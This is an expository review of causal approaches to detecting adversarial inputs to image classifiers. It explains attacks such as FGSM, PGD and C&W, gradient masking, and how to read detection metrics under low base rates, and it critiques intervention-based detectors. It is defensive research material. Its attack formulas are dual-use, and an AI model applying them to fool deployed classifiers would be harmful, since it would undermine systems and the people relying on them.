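# Causal methods for detecting adversarial inputs to neural classifiers

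## Adversarial inputs, detection and the two meanings of "cause"

An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is an input that an attacker has changed, usually slightly, so that a trained classifier gives it the wrong label. Most research concerns neural networks that take an image and return a probability for each label on a fixed list. Such a network can label nearly all ordinary photographs correctly and still mislabel altered copies that a person cannot tell from the originals. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing this in image classification. Researchers have since proposed many defences, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, observed that most were found soon after publication not to work as claimed.

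A small group of defences uses causal inference, the study of how to separate what produces an outcome from what merely accompanies it. Some of these methods switch off parts of a trained classifier and use the effect to judge whether an attacker has tampered with the input. Others build a causal model of how the images arose into the classifier. "Causal" therefore refers to the workings of the classifier in the first group and to the process that produced the images in the second.

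### How the standard attacks work

The usual example of an adversarial input is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that they had given to GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and shifted every pixel value by 0.007 on the network's input scale, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that the network's output changed from "panda" at 57.7% to "gibbon" at 99.3%. People cannot see the difference between the two pictures, but the definition of an adversarial input does not require the change to be invisible. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) counts an altered image as misclassified when its output label differs from the label that people gave the original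 image.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of many tiny changes. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size m, and an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so shifting each by 0.007 can increase the sum by about a thousand times m.

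An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, so a meaningful test needs an attack budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. The budget usually limits how much each pixel can change, for example by 8 of 255 brightness levels, but not how many pixels can change (the L∞ distance). Other budgets limit the number of altered pixels (L0) or the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images (L2).

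Four attacks recur throughout the literature, and all of them use the gradient of the classifier's loss. The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss.

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one full step: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). With a large budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it pushed a simple classifier of handwritten digits to an error rate of 99.9%.
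- BIM, the basic iterative method from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), takes many small steps of the same kind and after each one clips the pixels back to within ε of the original.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, also takes many steps, but starts from a random point inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it up to 100,000 times on single images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, which is their reason for treating it as about the strongest attack that gradients allow.
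- C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong label. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes it as an optimisation with two terms, one for the wrong prediction and one for the distance from the original, and a search for the best balance between them.

These four attacks are not independent tests. Carlini and colleagues call BIM nearly identical to PGD apart from the random start, and point out that FGSM was meant to illustrate the linear explanation of adversarial examples, not to seriously test a defence.

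### Flagging, restoring and classifying

Papers on defence often mix three aims. The first is to flag an adversarial input so that the system can refuse it or pass it to a person. The second is to recover the right label for an input that has fooled the classifier, for instance by removing the part of the image that carries the attack. The third is to build a classifier that gives the right label whether or not the input has been attacked.

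Each aim needs its own measure. For flagging, it is the share of adversarial inputs that raise an alarm, set against the share of clean inputs that do. For restoring, it is the share of adversarial inputs that get their old label back, and also how many clean inputs lose theirs in the process. For classifying, it is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Mądry and colleagues express this last aim as a problem with two opponents:

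minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. The attacker picks the worst change within the budget, and training then adjusts the weights to counter it. Mądry and colleagues trained networks this way. Against the strongest attacks they tried, accuracy stayed above 89% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and was 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

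A detector that flags 95% of attacks is not necessarily better than a classifier with 46% robust accuracy, because the detector doesn't provide the right label for the inputs it flags, and a person or another system still has to handle them. Detection rates also depend on which images are counted. If an attack fails and the classifier keeps the right label, the altered image is not an adversarial input, and a test that includes such images will give a different detection rate from one that leaves them out.

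### Measuring a detector

A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Its detection rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of adversarial inputs it flags. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs it flags. A looser threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold, and the area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the detector's performance. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

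The AUROC covers all thresholds, including those that no one could use because they flag a third of all clean inputs. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) therefore recommends looking at the curve only up to a false positive rate that the user can cope with. Nor does the AUROC depend on how common attacks are, and for anyone who has to act on the alarms that matters a great deal. If a share π of all inputs is adversarial, then the share of flagged inputs that are truly adversarial, called precision, is

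precision = π · TPR / ( π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR )

For a detector that catches 90% of attacks, the formula gives these values:

| Share of inputs that are adversarial | Precision at 5% false positives | Precision at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 15.4% | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 8.3% |

The top row matches a test set that is half clean and half adversarial. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which deals with defences against faked media, gives an example in which 1% of inputs are attacks and the false positive rate is 1%. Of 100,000 inputs, 1,000 are attacks. The defence stops 900 of them and also intervenes in 990 harmless cases, so more than half its alarms are false.

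Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gave the example of a computer network where 2 in every 100,000 events are intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He doubted that an operator would keep answering alarms that were mostly false. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised software agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alarms for each true one. The same arithmetic applies to detectors for image classifiers.

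The formula also treats the detection rate as fixed, but an attacker who knows the detector can design attacks that lower it.

### Gradient masking

A defence can also look strong because it disrupts the attack used to test it. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A very small change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM or PGD has no direction to follow. Inputs that would fool the classifier still exist, but the attack cannot find them by following the gradient. This problem is called gradient masking. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) applies the term to any defence that works by making the gradient useless, whether too small, too noisy or pointed the wrong way, even if the defender did not intend it.

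Defensive distillation is the best-known defence that looked strong against the attacks of its day. It trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, and in early tests it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's new attack then succeeded every time against distilled networks, partly because it computed the gradient from the logits, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities.

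Carlini and colleagues list several checks. Attacks with many steps should beat attacks with one. A larger budget should always help the attacker, and with a very large one accuracy should drop to the level of guessing. Attacks that only query the classifier and compare its answers should do worse than attacks that use gradients; if they do better, the gradients are misleading. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that a truly robust model should not lose much accuracy when the tester switches to a stronger attack. The same checks apply to detectors, since a detection score that involves counting or cut-offs can block the gradient, as rounding does.

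### Causal models in one example

Two schools send in equal numbers of handwritten digits, all of them threes and sevens. Pupils at school A write on yellow paper, and 90% of their digits are sevens. Pupils at school B write on white paper, and 10% of theirs are sevens. A structural causal model of this situation consists of a set of variables with an equation for each, which gives the variable's value from its direct causes and some random noise N:

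- school S = A or B, with equal chances
- digit Y = f(S, N₁)
- paper P = yellow if S is A, white if S is B
- image X = g(Y, P, N₂), where N₂ stands for the variation in a pupil's hand

In these data, 90% of the digits on yellow paper are sevens. This correlation is spurious, since neither the paper color nor the digit causes the other. It arises because the school, a confounder, influences both.

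An intervention, written do(·), sets a variable from outside. Under do(P = yellow) someone hands yellow paper to every pupil in both schools. In the model this means deleting the equation for P, putting "yellow" in its place and leaving the other equations alone. The share of sevens on yellow paper is now one half:

Pr(Y = 7 | P = yellow) = 0.9, but Pr(Y = 7 | do(P = yellow)) = 0.5

The share of sevens is also one half under do(P = white), so the paper has no causal effect on the digit. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) makes the same point with storks. The number of storks may help predict the human birth rate, but importing storks would not raise it.

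A counterfactual concerns one particular case. For example, a pupil at school B wrote a three on white paper, and we ask how the image would have looked on yellow paper. We keep this pupil's digit and hand movement, change only the paper colour P, and recompute the image X, which gives the same three on a yellow background. A classifier that has learned to rely on colour may well label this image a seven, and an attacker can produce exactly this image by tinting the scan. Attackers can thus exploit spurious correlations, but it does not follow that the faint patterns of FGSM or PGD work the same way. Several causal defences assume that they do, whereas the addition argument of Goodfellow and colleagues does not need this assumption.

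### Causes in the network and causes in the data

Suppose we train a classifier on the schools' images. The network is itself a structural causal model. Each layer computes its values from the previous layer, usually without noise, using equations that anyone with the weights can read. Post-hoc methods test which parts of a trained network cause its output by setting an internal value to zero, running the network again and comparing the outputs. *CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024) removes one filter, a learned pattern detector inside the network, and records how far the probability of the predicted label falls.

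Built-in methods model the factors in the world that cause an image and its label, such as the digit, the writing style or the lighting. Researchers cannot change one of these factors and observe the result with everything else the same, so they have to assume which variables influence which and then estimate the equations from data. *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) introduces deep CAMA, a classifier in which the causes of an image are its label, its style and any manipulation, and an attack is an intervention on the manipulation. So the attacker intervenes in a built-in method, whereas the defender intervenes in a post-hoc method.

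A feature can cause a network's output without causing the true label. Suppose one filter in the schools' classifier responds to yellow. Removing it lowers the probability of "seven" for images on yellow paper, so the filter is a cause of the network's output. Yet yellow paper has no effect on which digit a pupil writes. A "causal feature" in the post-hoc sense can therefore be spurious in the data, and need not be sound or robust. This may not matter for a detector, which only needs the removal of filters to affect clean and adversarial inputs differently. That can be tested experimentally. A built-in method depends much more on its assumptions, because a wrong causal graph leads it to treat the wrong things as stable.

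### Predicting a cause from its effect

The idea that causal direction is related to classifier fragility goes back to Schölkopf and colleagues. When someone writes a seven, their intention to write it causes the image. A digit classifier infers the intention from the image, so it predicts a cause from its effect. Schölkopf and colleagues call this anticausal prediction and observe that it is very common in machine learning.

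Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect carries no information about how often each cause occurs. For example, how people draw sevens does not depend on how many sevens there are. Pr(X | Y), the chance of an image given the digit, can therefore stay fixed while Pr(Y) changes. But a classifier learns Pr(Y | X), which changes with Pr(Y). Suppose 2% of sevens and 1% of ones come out as the same ambiguous stroke. If sevens and ones are equally common, the stroke is a seven with probability 67%. In a batch with nine ones for every seven, the probability falls to 18%, even though people draw both digits the same way as before. They therefore advise learning Pr(X | Y) first and obtaining the label through Bayes' rule, Pr(Y | X) = Pr(X | Y) Pr(Y) / Pr(X). Deep CAMA takes this approach.

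The 2012 paper was about shifts in data, and its empirical part reanalysed three earlier studies on learning from unlabelled examples. In *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) extended the argument to adversarial inputs. They distinguish weak generalisation, to new data from the same distribution, from strong generalisation, to inputs outside the range of the training data. Physical mechanisms tend to be continuous and to hold everywhere, so a model that has captured one from cause to effect may extrapolate well. But the inverse of a well-behaved function can be unstable, with small changes in the effect leading to large changes in the inferred cause. They regard adversarial inputs as this kind of failure of strong generalisation.

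Kilbertus and colleagues propose a search as the remedy. Given the true causal model, a program can try every possible cause, compute its effect and compare that effect with the input. To classify a picture of a cat, it would render every object in a library from every angle until one rendering reproduced the picture, and then return that object's name. They state as a corollary that such a procedure "cannot be fooled". The proof requires a deterministic model, a finite list of causes and an exact match. If an attacker changes one pixel by one brightness level, there may be no exact match, in which case the procedure flags the input but returns no label. Allowing small differences would let it return a label, but the guarantee would hold only if no rendering of another object came within the same tolerance. Kilbertus and colleagues name learning a reliable causal model and searching it efficiently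 as the main difficulties. An ordinary feed-forward network, which performs a fixed amount of computation on every input, cannot carry out such a search.

There is little evidence that causal direction explains why classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Kilbertus and colleagues knew of only one successful attack outside anticausal prediction, on a generative model, and they attribute it to the part of that model that works backwards from the image. But researchers had looked for attacks mainly in image, sound and text recognition, which are anticausal tasks, so the pattern may only reflect where they looked. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation requires many inputs and a roughly linear response, and it would apply equally to a network that predicts effects from causes.

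## Measuring the causal effect of hidden features: the autoencoder study of 2019

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *When Causal Intervention Meets Adversarial Examples and Image Masking*, proposed intervening inside a trained network to find adversarial inputs. They measured how strongly certain hidden features of an image classifier affect its output, and found that the effect almost disappears when the image has been attacked. They concluded that the measurement "could be used to identify adversarial examples".

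The 2019 study took its method from Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), who used it in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* to explain the decisions of image classifiers, not to detect attacks. Both studies treat the network itself as a causal system.

### The network as a structural causal model

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, prove that every feedforward network corresponds to a structural causal model with the neurons as its variables. Unobserved factors outside the network cause the input values. Substituting the equations into one another removes the hidden neurons and leaves a model in which the inputs cause the output directly. In this smaller model, the average causal effect of setting input xᵢ to the value α is

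ACE = E[ y | do(xᵢ = α) ] − baseline

The expectation E averages the output y over the values of all the other inputs. The baseline averages that expectation over every value xᵢ could take. The calculation assumes that inputs do not cause one another. Chattopadhyay and colleagues defend this assumption for images by pointing out that someone can paint over one part of a picture without changing the pixels next to it.

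One of their experiments shows the advantage of intervening. They trained a small recurrent network on sequences in which only the first three values matter for the label. Integrated gradients, a standard method that assigns importance by following gradients, gave the third value some weight, while the causal method gave it none. Replacing the third value with random noise changed none of a million predictions, so the network was not using it.

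A detector has to judge one image at a time, so it needs the individual causal effect, which is the output after the intervention minus the output for the same image without the intervention. This can differ greatly from the average effect, which describes the network as a whole. If a network computed y = a · b, raising a from 2 to 3 would add 5 to the output when b is 5 and 100 when b is 100.

A full model of a large network has too many variables for a person to read, so Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, fitted a simpler one. They reduced each filter's response to a single number, its overall size, and used regression to predict that number from the filters in the previous layer. They could then estimate how much accuracy the network would lose without a filter by setting that filter to zero in the fitted model.

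To check the fit, Narendra and colleagues had the causal model classify CIFAR-10 photographs by itself. It scored 90.2% for VGG19, against the network's own 91%; 72.7% for ResNet32, against 92.4%; and 83.0% for LeNet5, against 70.6%. They call these results satisfactory. But a substitute that is much more or less accurate than the network is not doing the same computation, so the effects measured in it may not hold for the network.

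### Compressing activations into features

Harradon and colleagues had two reasons for not intervening on single neurons. A statement such as "neuron 412 caused the network to report a pedestrian" explains little to a person. The activations in a layer also depend on one another, so changing one alone can produce a combination that no image would cause.

They therefore inserted autoencoders at three or four points in the network. An autoencoder has an encoder c, which compresses the layer's activations a into a smaller set of features, and a decoder d, which rebuilds the activations from those features. Each feature is a map that shows where in the picture something appears, such as a head or a person's outline. The remaining layers, r, then process the rebuilt activations as usual. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

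- The shallow reconstruction loss, |d(c(a)) − a|₁, is the total absolute difference between the rebuilt and the original activations.
- The deep reconstruction loss, KL( r(a) ‖ r(d(c(a))) ), measures how far the network's output probabilities move when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same.
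- The interpretability loss favours features that are sparse, smooth across the image and independent of one another.

The deep loss gets by far the largest weight, so the autoencoder can change the activations somewhat as long as the network's output stays nearly the same. This freedom makes it easier to find features that people can interpret.

Harradon and colleagues then ran many images through the network and set each feature map to zero at random, with a probability of 10%. They averaged each map into one number, sorted the numbers into two bins, and fitted a probabilistic causal model in which the features at one level depend on those at the level before. From this model they computed the effect of a feature on the output:

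Effect(xᵢ → xⱼ, Z) = P( xⱼ | do(xᵢ), Z′ ) − P( xⱼ | Z′ )

Expected effect = Σ P( xᵢ | Z ) · Effect(xᵢ → xⱼ, Z), summed over the possible values of xᵢ

Here xᵢ is a value of the feature, xⱼ is the output, Z is everything known about the case, and Z′ is the part of Z that the feature does not influence. The effect is how much setting the feature changes the probability of an output, compared with leaving the feature alone. The expected effect averages this change over the values the feature is likely to have.

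Gains and losses can cancel in this average. Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.75 to "pedestrian". Setting its "head" feature to high raises the probability to 0.85, and setting it to low reduces it to 0.40. If the evidence makes "high" 80% likely, the expected effect is only 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × (−0.35) = 0.01, even though changing the feature from low to high raises the probability by 0.45.

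In a network that recognises pedestrians, Harradon and colleagues found expected effects of up to 0.17. A feature that responded to a person's outline had an expected effect of 0.097 over the whole dataset and 0.13 on one image. A feature for feet had an expected effect of only 0.0007, which suggests that visible feet hardly affect this network's output.

### The measurements on altered images

Yang and colleagues used the same three losses and formula, and set one feature at a time to zero. They tested three classifiers: CheXNet, a 121-layer network that detects signs of 14 diseases in chest X-rays; VGG16, trained on ImageNet; and a network with two convolutional layers for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They measured the expected effect on unaltered images, on images with a random 10% of their area masked, and on adversarial images. The iterative attacks ran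 for 10 steps.

The expected effect of feature 7 at level 10 of CheXNet was 1.4 × 10⁻² on unaltered images, −1.2 × 10⁻⁵ after random masking and −5.6 × 10⁻⁶ under FGSM. The table lists the effects of this feature and the five from the other two networks, in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Network, level and feature | Unaltered | Randomly masked | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXNet, 10 and 7 | 1,378 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
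| Fashion-MNIST, 2 and 3 | 49.5 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2 and 7 | 24.6 | −4.1 | −2.6 |
| ImageNet, 3 and 2 | 42.0 | 6.1 | −5.2 |
| ImageNet, 9 and 10 | 893 | 7.2 | −28.9 |
| ImageNet, 13 and 6 | 67.6 | 0.2 | −6.9 |

Yang and colleagues also masked images for four more CheXNet features, and the effect fell sharply each time. Across all ten features, masking made the effect between 6 and about 6,200 times smaller. The effect of a hidden feature therefore depends heavily on the condition of the image in three quite different networks. This complicates explanations of a classifier, because a feature that matters on clean images may hardly matter on damaged ones.

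The figures still need some caution. Two different CheXNet features have the same effect on unaltered images to five digits, 3.1939 × 10⁻³, which may be a copying error. The meaning of the last two columns is also not quite clear. The most natural reading is that every column gives the effect of zeroing the feature, on different versions of the images. But Yang and colleagues also describe the masking and the attacks as interventions, so the last two columns could instead give the effect of altering the image while the feature stays at zero. In that case, the drop from the "unaltered" column would be a difference between the results of two different experiments.

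### Whether a smaller effect reveals an attack

Even on the natural reading, the size of the effect does not distinguish attacks from harmless damage. Yang and colleagues tried four attacks on the CheXNet feature in the first row of the table: FGSM, BIM, PGD and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which pushes a few pixels to their darkest or brightest value. The attacks made the effect between about 180 and 3,500 times smaller, and random masking made it about 1,200 times smaller. A detector that flagged small effects would therefore also flag X-rays partly hidden by a label or a piece of equipment.

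The sign of the effect looks more promising on ImageNet, where it is positive for all three features after masking and negative under FGSM. On the other two datasets it is negative in both cases. The sign also varies between attacks. For the CheXNet feature, the effect was −5.6 × 10⁻⁶ under FGSM and −4.0 × 10⁻⁶ under PGD, but 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ under BIM and 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ under the saliency map attack. BIM and PGD are almost the same attack, so it is hard to see why a real signature of tampering would change sign between them. These values may be small fluctuations around zero, but Yang and colleagues give no measure of spread that would show whether they are.

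Yang and colleagues report only average effects. Without the effects on individual images, nobody can choose a threshold or calculate a detection rate or a false positive rate. In the slides for their 2019 conference talk, they repeat that the effect "holds promises for detecting adversarial examples", but again give no detection rate. They also propose a causal effect map, which shades the pixels of an X-ray by their effect on the diagnosis. They show that the map responds to attacks on example images, but these examples do not establish its error rates.

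A large difference in average score between clean and adversarial images can go with poor detection if individual images vary enough, and a tiny difference can go with fairly good detection. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, also inserted an autoencoder into image classifiers, and trained part of it to score named concepts such as "beard". Their detection score is the entropy of these concept scores, which is high when the scores don't clearly indicate which concepts are present. At one layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the average entropy was 0.185 for clean images and 0.186 for FGSM images, yet they report an AUROC of 0.869 for that layer.

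Ding and colleagues also averaged the score over clean images that the classifier got wrong. At an early layer of a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of faces, the average entropy rose by 0.031 for these images and by only 0.009 for images attacked with FGSM. Like the random masking results in the 2019 study, this suggests that a score can respond to difficult images in general.

### What the autoencoder adds to the measurement

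Harradon and colleagues expected that changing a feature in the autoencoder, rather than a neuron directly, would keep the rebuilt activations realistic. Later research gives reason to doubt this. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common techniques, including one that rebuilds activations with a sparse autoencoder, which uses only a few features at a time. All three moved the activations away from those that occur naturally. Grant and colleagues consider this harmless when the difference does not affect later layers. It can mislead when the altered activations trigger pathways that ordinary inputs do not, because the experimenter then measures behaviour the network does not normally show.

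The deep loss may make this more likely. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 small with a similar loss, which compares only the final outputs. The outputs stayed close to the original ones, but the activations in the layers between the autoencoder and the output did not, so the model may have computed its outputs differently. Adding a loss on the activations in those later layers largely corrected this. Harradon and colleagues' shallow loss covers only the autoencoder's own layer and has a low weight.

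An unnatural intervention may still be good enough for a detector, but the autoencoder could also explain why masking and attacks look so similar in the 2019 figures. An autoencoder that has learned to compress ordinary images may rebuild any unusual image badly. Zeroing one of its features would then reveal little about the original classifier. Yang and colleagues' measurements cannot rule out this explanation.

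*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) shows what a proper test of detection with autoencoder features involves. It presents SAEgis, a detector for models that take both images and text. Without intervening on anything, SAEgis counts how many attack-related features are active in an image and flags the image if the count is higher than for 98% of clean development images. Detection rates became stable only with 128 features or more, which is a reason to doubt that any single feature, like those in the 2019 study, could detect attacks alone.

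The same tests show that a threshold can fail on new kinds of images. One version of SAEgis, set for a false positive rate of 2% on everyday photographs, was tested on 100 clean and 100 attacked medical images. It caught 92 of the attacked images but also flagged about 41 of the clean ones, based on its precision of 69.1%. Combining features from three layers reduced the false alarms to about 13.

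## Masking the pixels that drove the decision

A defender can also intervene on the image itself, without an autoencoder or a search for hidden features. Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, blacked out the pixels that had contributed most to a classifier's decision and checked whether the label changed. They expected an adversarial input's wrong label to depend on a few influential pixels, and so to change once those were masked. A clean photograph usually shows its object in many pixels, so it should keep its label.

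The pixels cause the network's output, not the object in the photograph, so the check is causal in the post-hoc sense. Jha and colleagues describe it as adding reasoning in the causal direction to a classifier that predicts causes from effects, but it does not repair that anticausal prediction.

### Scoring pixels with Integrated Gradients

To find the influential pixels, Jha and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It gives every pixel an attribution, a number that is positive if the pixel raised the score of the predicted label and negative if it lowered it. The method compares the image x with a baseline x′, often an entirely black image, and follows the gradient while the picture fades in from black:

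IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢF( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

Here F is the network's score for the label, ∂ᵢF is the gradient of that score with respect to pixel i, and α runs from 0 (the black image) to 1 (the real one). The attribution for pixel i is its change in brightness times the average gradient as α goes from 0 to 1.

The averaging helps when the gradient at the image itself would mislead. Suppose the score rises with a pixel's value up to 1 and then stays level, F = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the gradient is zero, as if the pixel did not matter. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average gradient is therefore 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the amount the pixel raised the score. With many pixels, the attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls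 this property completeness and explains that it gives the size and sign of an attribution a definite meaning.

Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. Blacking out one pixel does not necessarily lower the score by that pixel's attribution, because a pixel's effect can depend on the other pixels.

The choice of baseline also affects which pixels get attribution. With a black baseline, a black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets no attribution, however strongly the network responds to it, so the method cannot find evidence in the darkest parts of a picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that several sets of axioms single out Integrated Gradients as the right method, but each derivation fixes the path in advance, so the result still depends on assumptions.

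### The causal neighbourhood

Jha and colleagues define the causal neighbourhood of an image as all the versions of it that someone could make by blacking out any selection of its most influential pixels. The size of the neighbourhood depends on a number δ, the share of pixels that are available for masking. They use only pixels with positive attributions. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Compute the attribution of every pixel, drop the pixels whose attribution is not positive, and sort the rest from highest to lowest.
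2. Black out a small share from the top of the list and classify the image again.
3. If the label is the same as before, enlarge the share by one step and repeat.
4. Stop when the label changes or the list runs out, and record the share masked at that point as the image's robustness, ρ.

A detector built on this flags every image whose ρ is at or below a chosen cut-off.

For each share of top pixels, the algorithm tests only the image in which all of them are masked, although the neighbourhood also contains every image in which only some are masked. In a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, the top 0.4% is 358 pixels, which can be masked in more than 10¹⁰⁷ combinations. Jha and colleagues justify testing only one image with a theorem that if masking some of the top pixels changes the label, masking all of them changes it too.

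The theorem assumes that the network is monotonic, meaning that removing a pixel with a positive attribution never helps the current label. This is true of a linear classifier with two labels, where each pixel adds a fixed amount to the score. It can fail as soon as two features interact. Take a classifier with two inputs that answers "yes" when

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − 2x₂ + 6x₁x₂

is positive and "no" when it is negative. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ an attribution of 3 and x₂ an attribution of 1. They add up to 4, which is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0), as completeness requires. Masking then has these effects:

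| Masked | Value of f | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | yes |
| x₁ | −1 | no |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | yes |

Both attributions are positive. Masking x₁ alone changes the label, but masking both features changes it back. A detector that masked the whole list at once would therefore miss this input, while the step-by-step version would catch it if its steps were small enough to mask x₁ alone.

Real image classifiers have far more interactions than this function, so there is little reason to expect them to be monotonic. An unchanged label after masking therefore does not prove that the label is stable throughout the neighbourhood. The detection rates do not depend on the theorem, though, because they come from masking the pixels and checking whether the label changed.

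### How often the label changes

Jha and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and ImageNet with FGSM, PGD, C&W and DeepFool, an attack that treats the classifier as roughly linear and looks for a small change to the image that will change its label. The table shows how many images changed label after masking. Any change on a clean image is a false positive.

| Images | ImageNet, top 0.4% masked | MNIST, top 20% masked |
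|---|---|---|
| Clean | 33% | 19% |
| PGD | 71% | 68% |
| FGSM | 71–76% | 72% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 67% |
| C&W | 97% | 53% |

The range for FGSM covers three attack budgets. The percentages of masked pixels are somewhat ambiguous, because they are shares of all pixels in the definition of the neighbourhood but shares of the pixels with positive attributions in the algorithm. The second reading is more plausible on MNIST, because a digit covers only about a fifth of its image and masking 20% of all pixels could erase nearly the whole digit.

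Masking changes the labels of attacked images clearly more often than those of clean ones, but the false positive rates are far too high for most uses. If one ImageNet photograph in ten were adversarial, only 19% of the images flagged in the PGD test and 25% in the C&W test would actually be adversarial. Masking fewer pixels changes fewer clean labels. With 0.1% of pixels masked on ImageNet, 18% of clean images change label, and with 10% masked on MNIST, 6% do. But attacked images are then also more likely to keep their wrong labels.

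One reason for the false alarms may be that masking a clean photograph is close to a sparse adversarial attack. Suppose an attack shifts every pixel by 2 of 255 brightness levels, and a typical pixel has a brightness of 128. Turning that pixel black changes it 64 times as much as the attack does. If 0.4% of such pixels are masked, the changes add up to about a quarter of the attack's total change, and they fall on the pixels that most affect the network's decision.

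Closeness to the boundary between two labels could also explain the results, and more simply than a concentration of influence in a few pixels. C&W and DeepFool look for the smallest change that alters the label, so their images tend to end up just past the boundary, where almost any disturbance could move them back across it. Masking exposes these two attacks most often on ImageNet. On MNIST, however, it exposes C&W least often, so closeness to the boundary cannot fully explain the results. Masking the same number of randomly chosen pixels would help to separate the two explanations, but Jha and colleagues do not report such a test.

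### Why patches are easier to catch

The method did best against adversarial patches. A patch is a conspicuous picture that an attacker can print and stick onto an object to make the classifier report, for example, a toaster, whatever else is in view. Jha and colleagues added three kinds of patch to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, kept the images that fooled the network Inception-v3, and masked the top 0.4% of pixels.

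| Patch | Photographs that fooled the network | Labels changed by masking |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 347 | 99.7% |
| Toaster | 376 | 98.1% |
| Baseball, 50 by 50 pixels | 747 | 99.2% |

The masking missed only 14 of these 1,470 images. A patch confines the cause of the wrong label to one part of the image, and most of the highest attributions fall inside that part. The baseball patch covers 2,500 pixels, so masking 358 pixels can destroy a seventh of it while the real object remains visible elsewhere. FGSM and PGD, by contrast, change pixels across the whole image, so masking a few hundred leaves nearly all of the changes in place.

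Jha and colleagues also varied the patch size from 25% to 40% and found smaller patches easier to detect. Overall, masking changed nearly 80% of labels, a lower figure than in the earlier test. A larger patch therefore helps an attacker evade the detector, but people are more likely to notice it. The clean photographs are masked in the same way as before, so about a third of them would presumably still raise an alarm.

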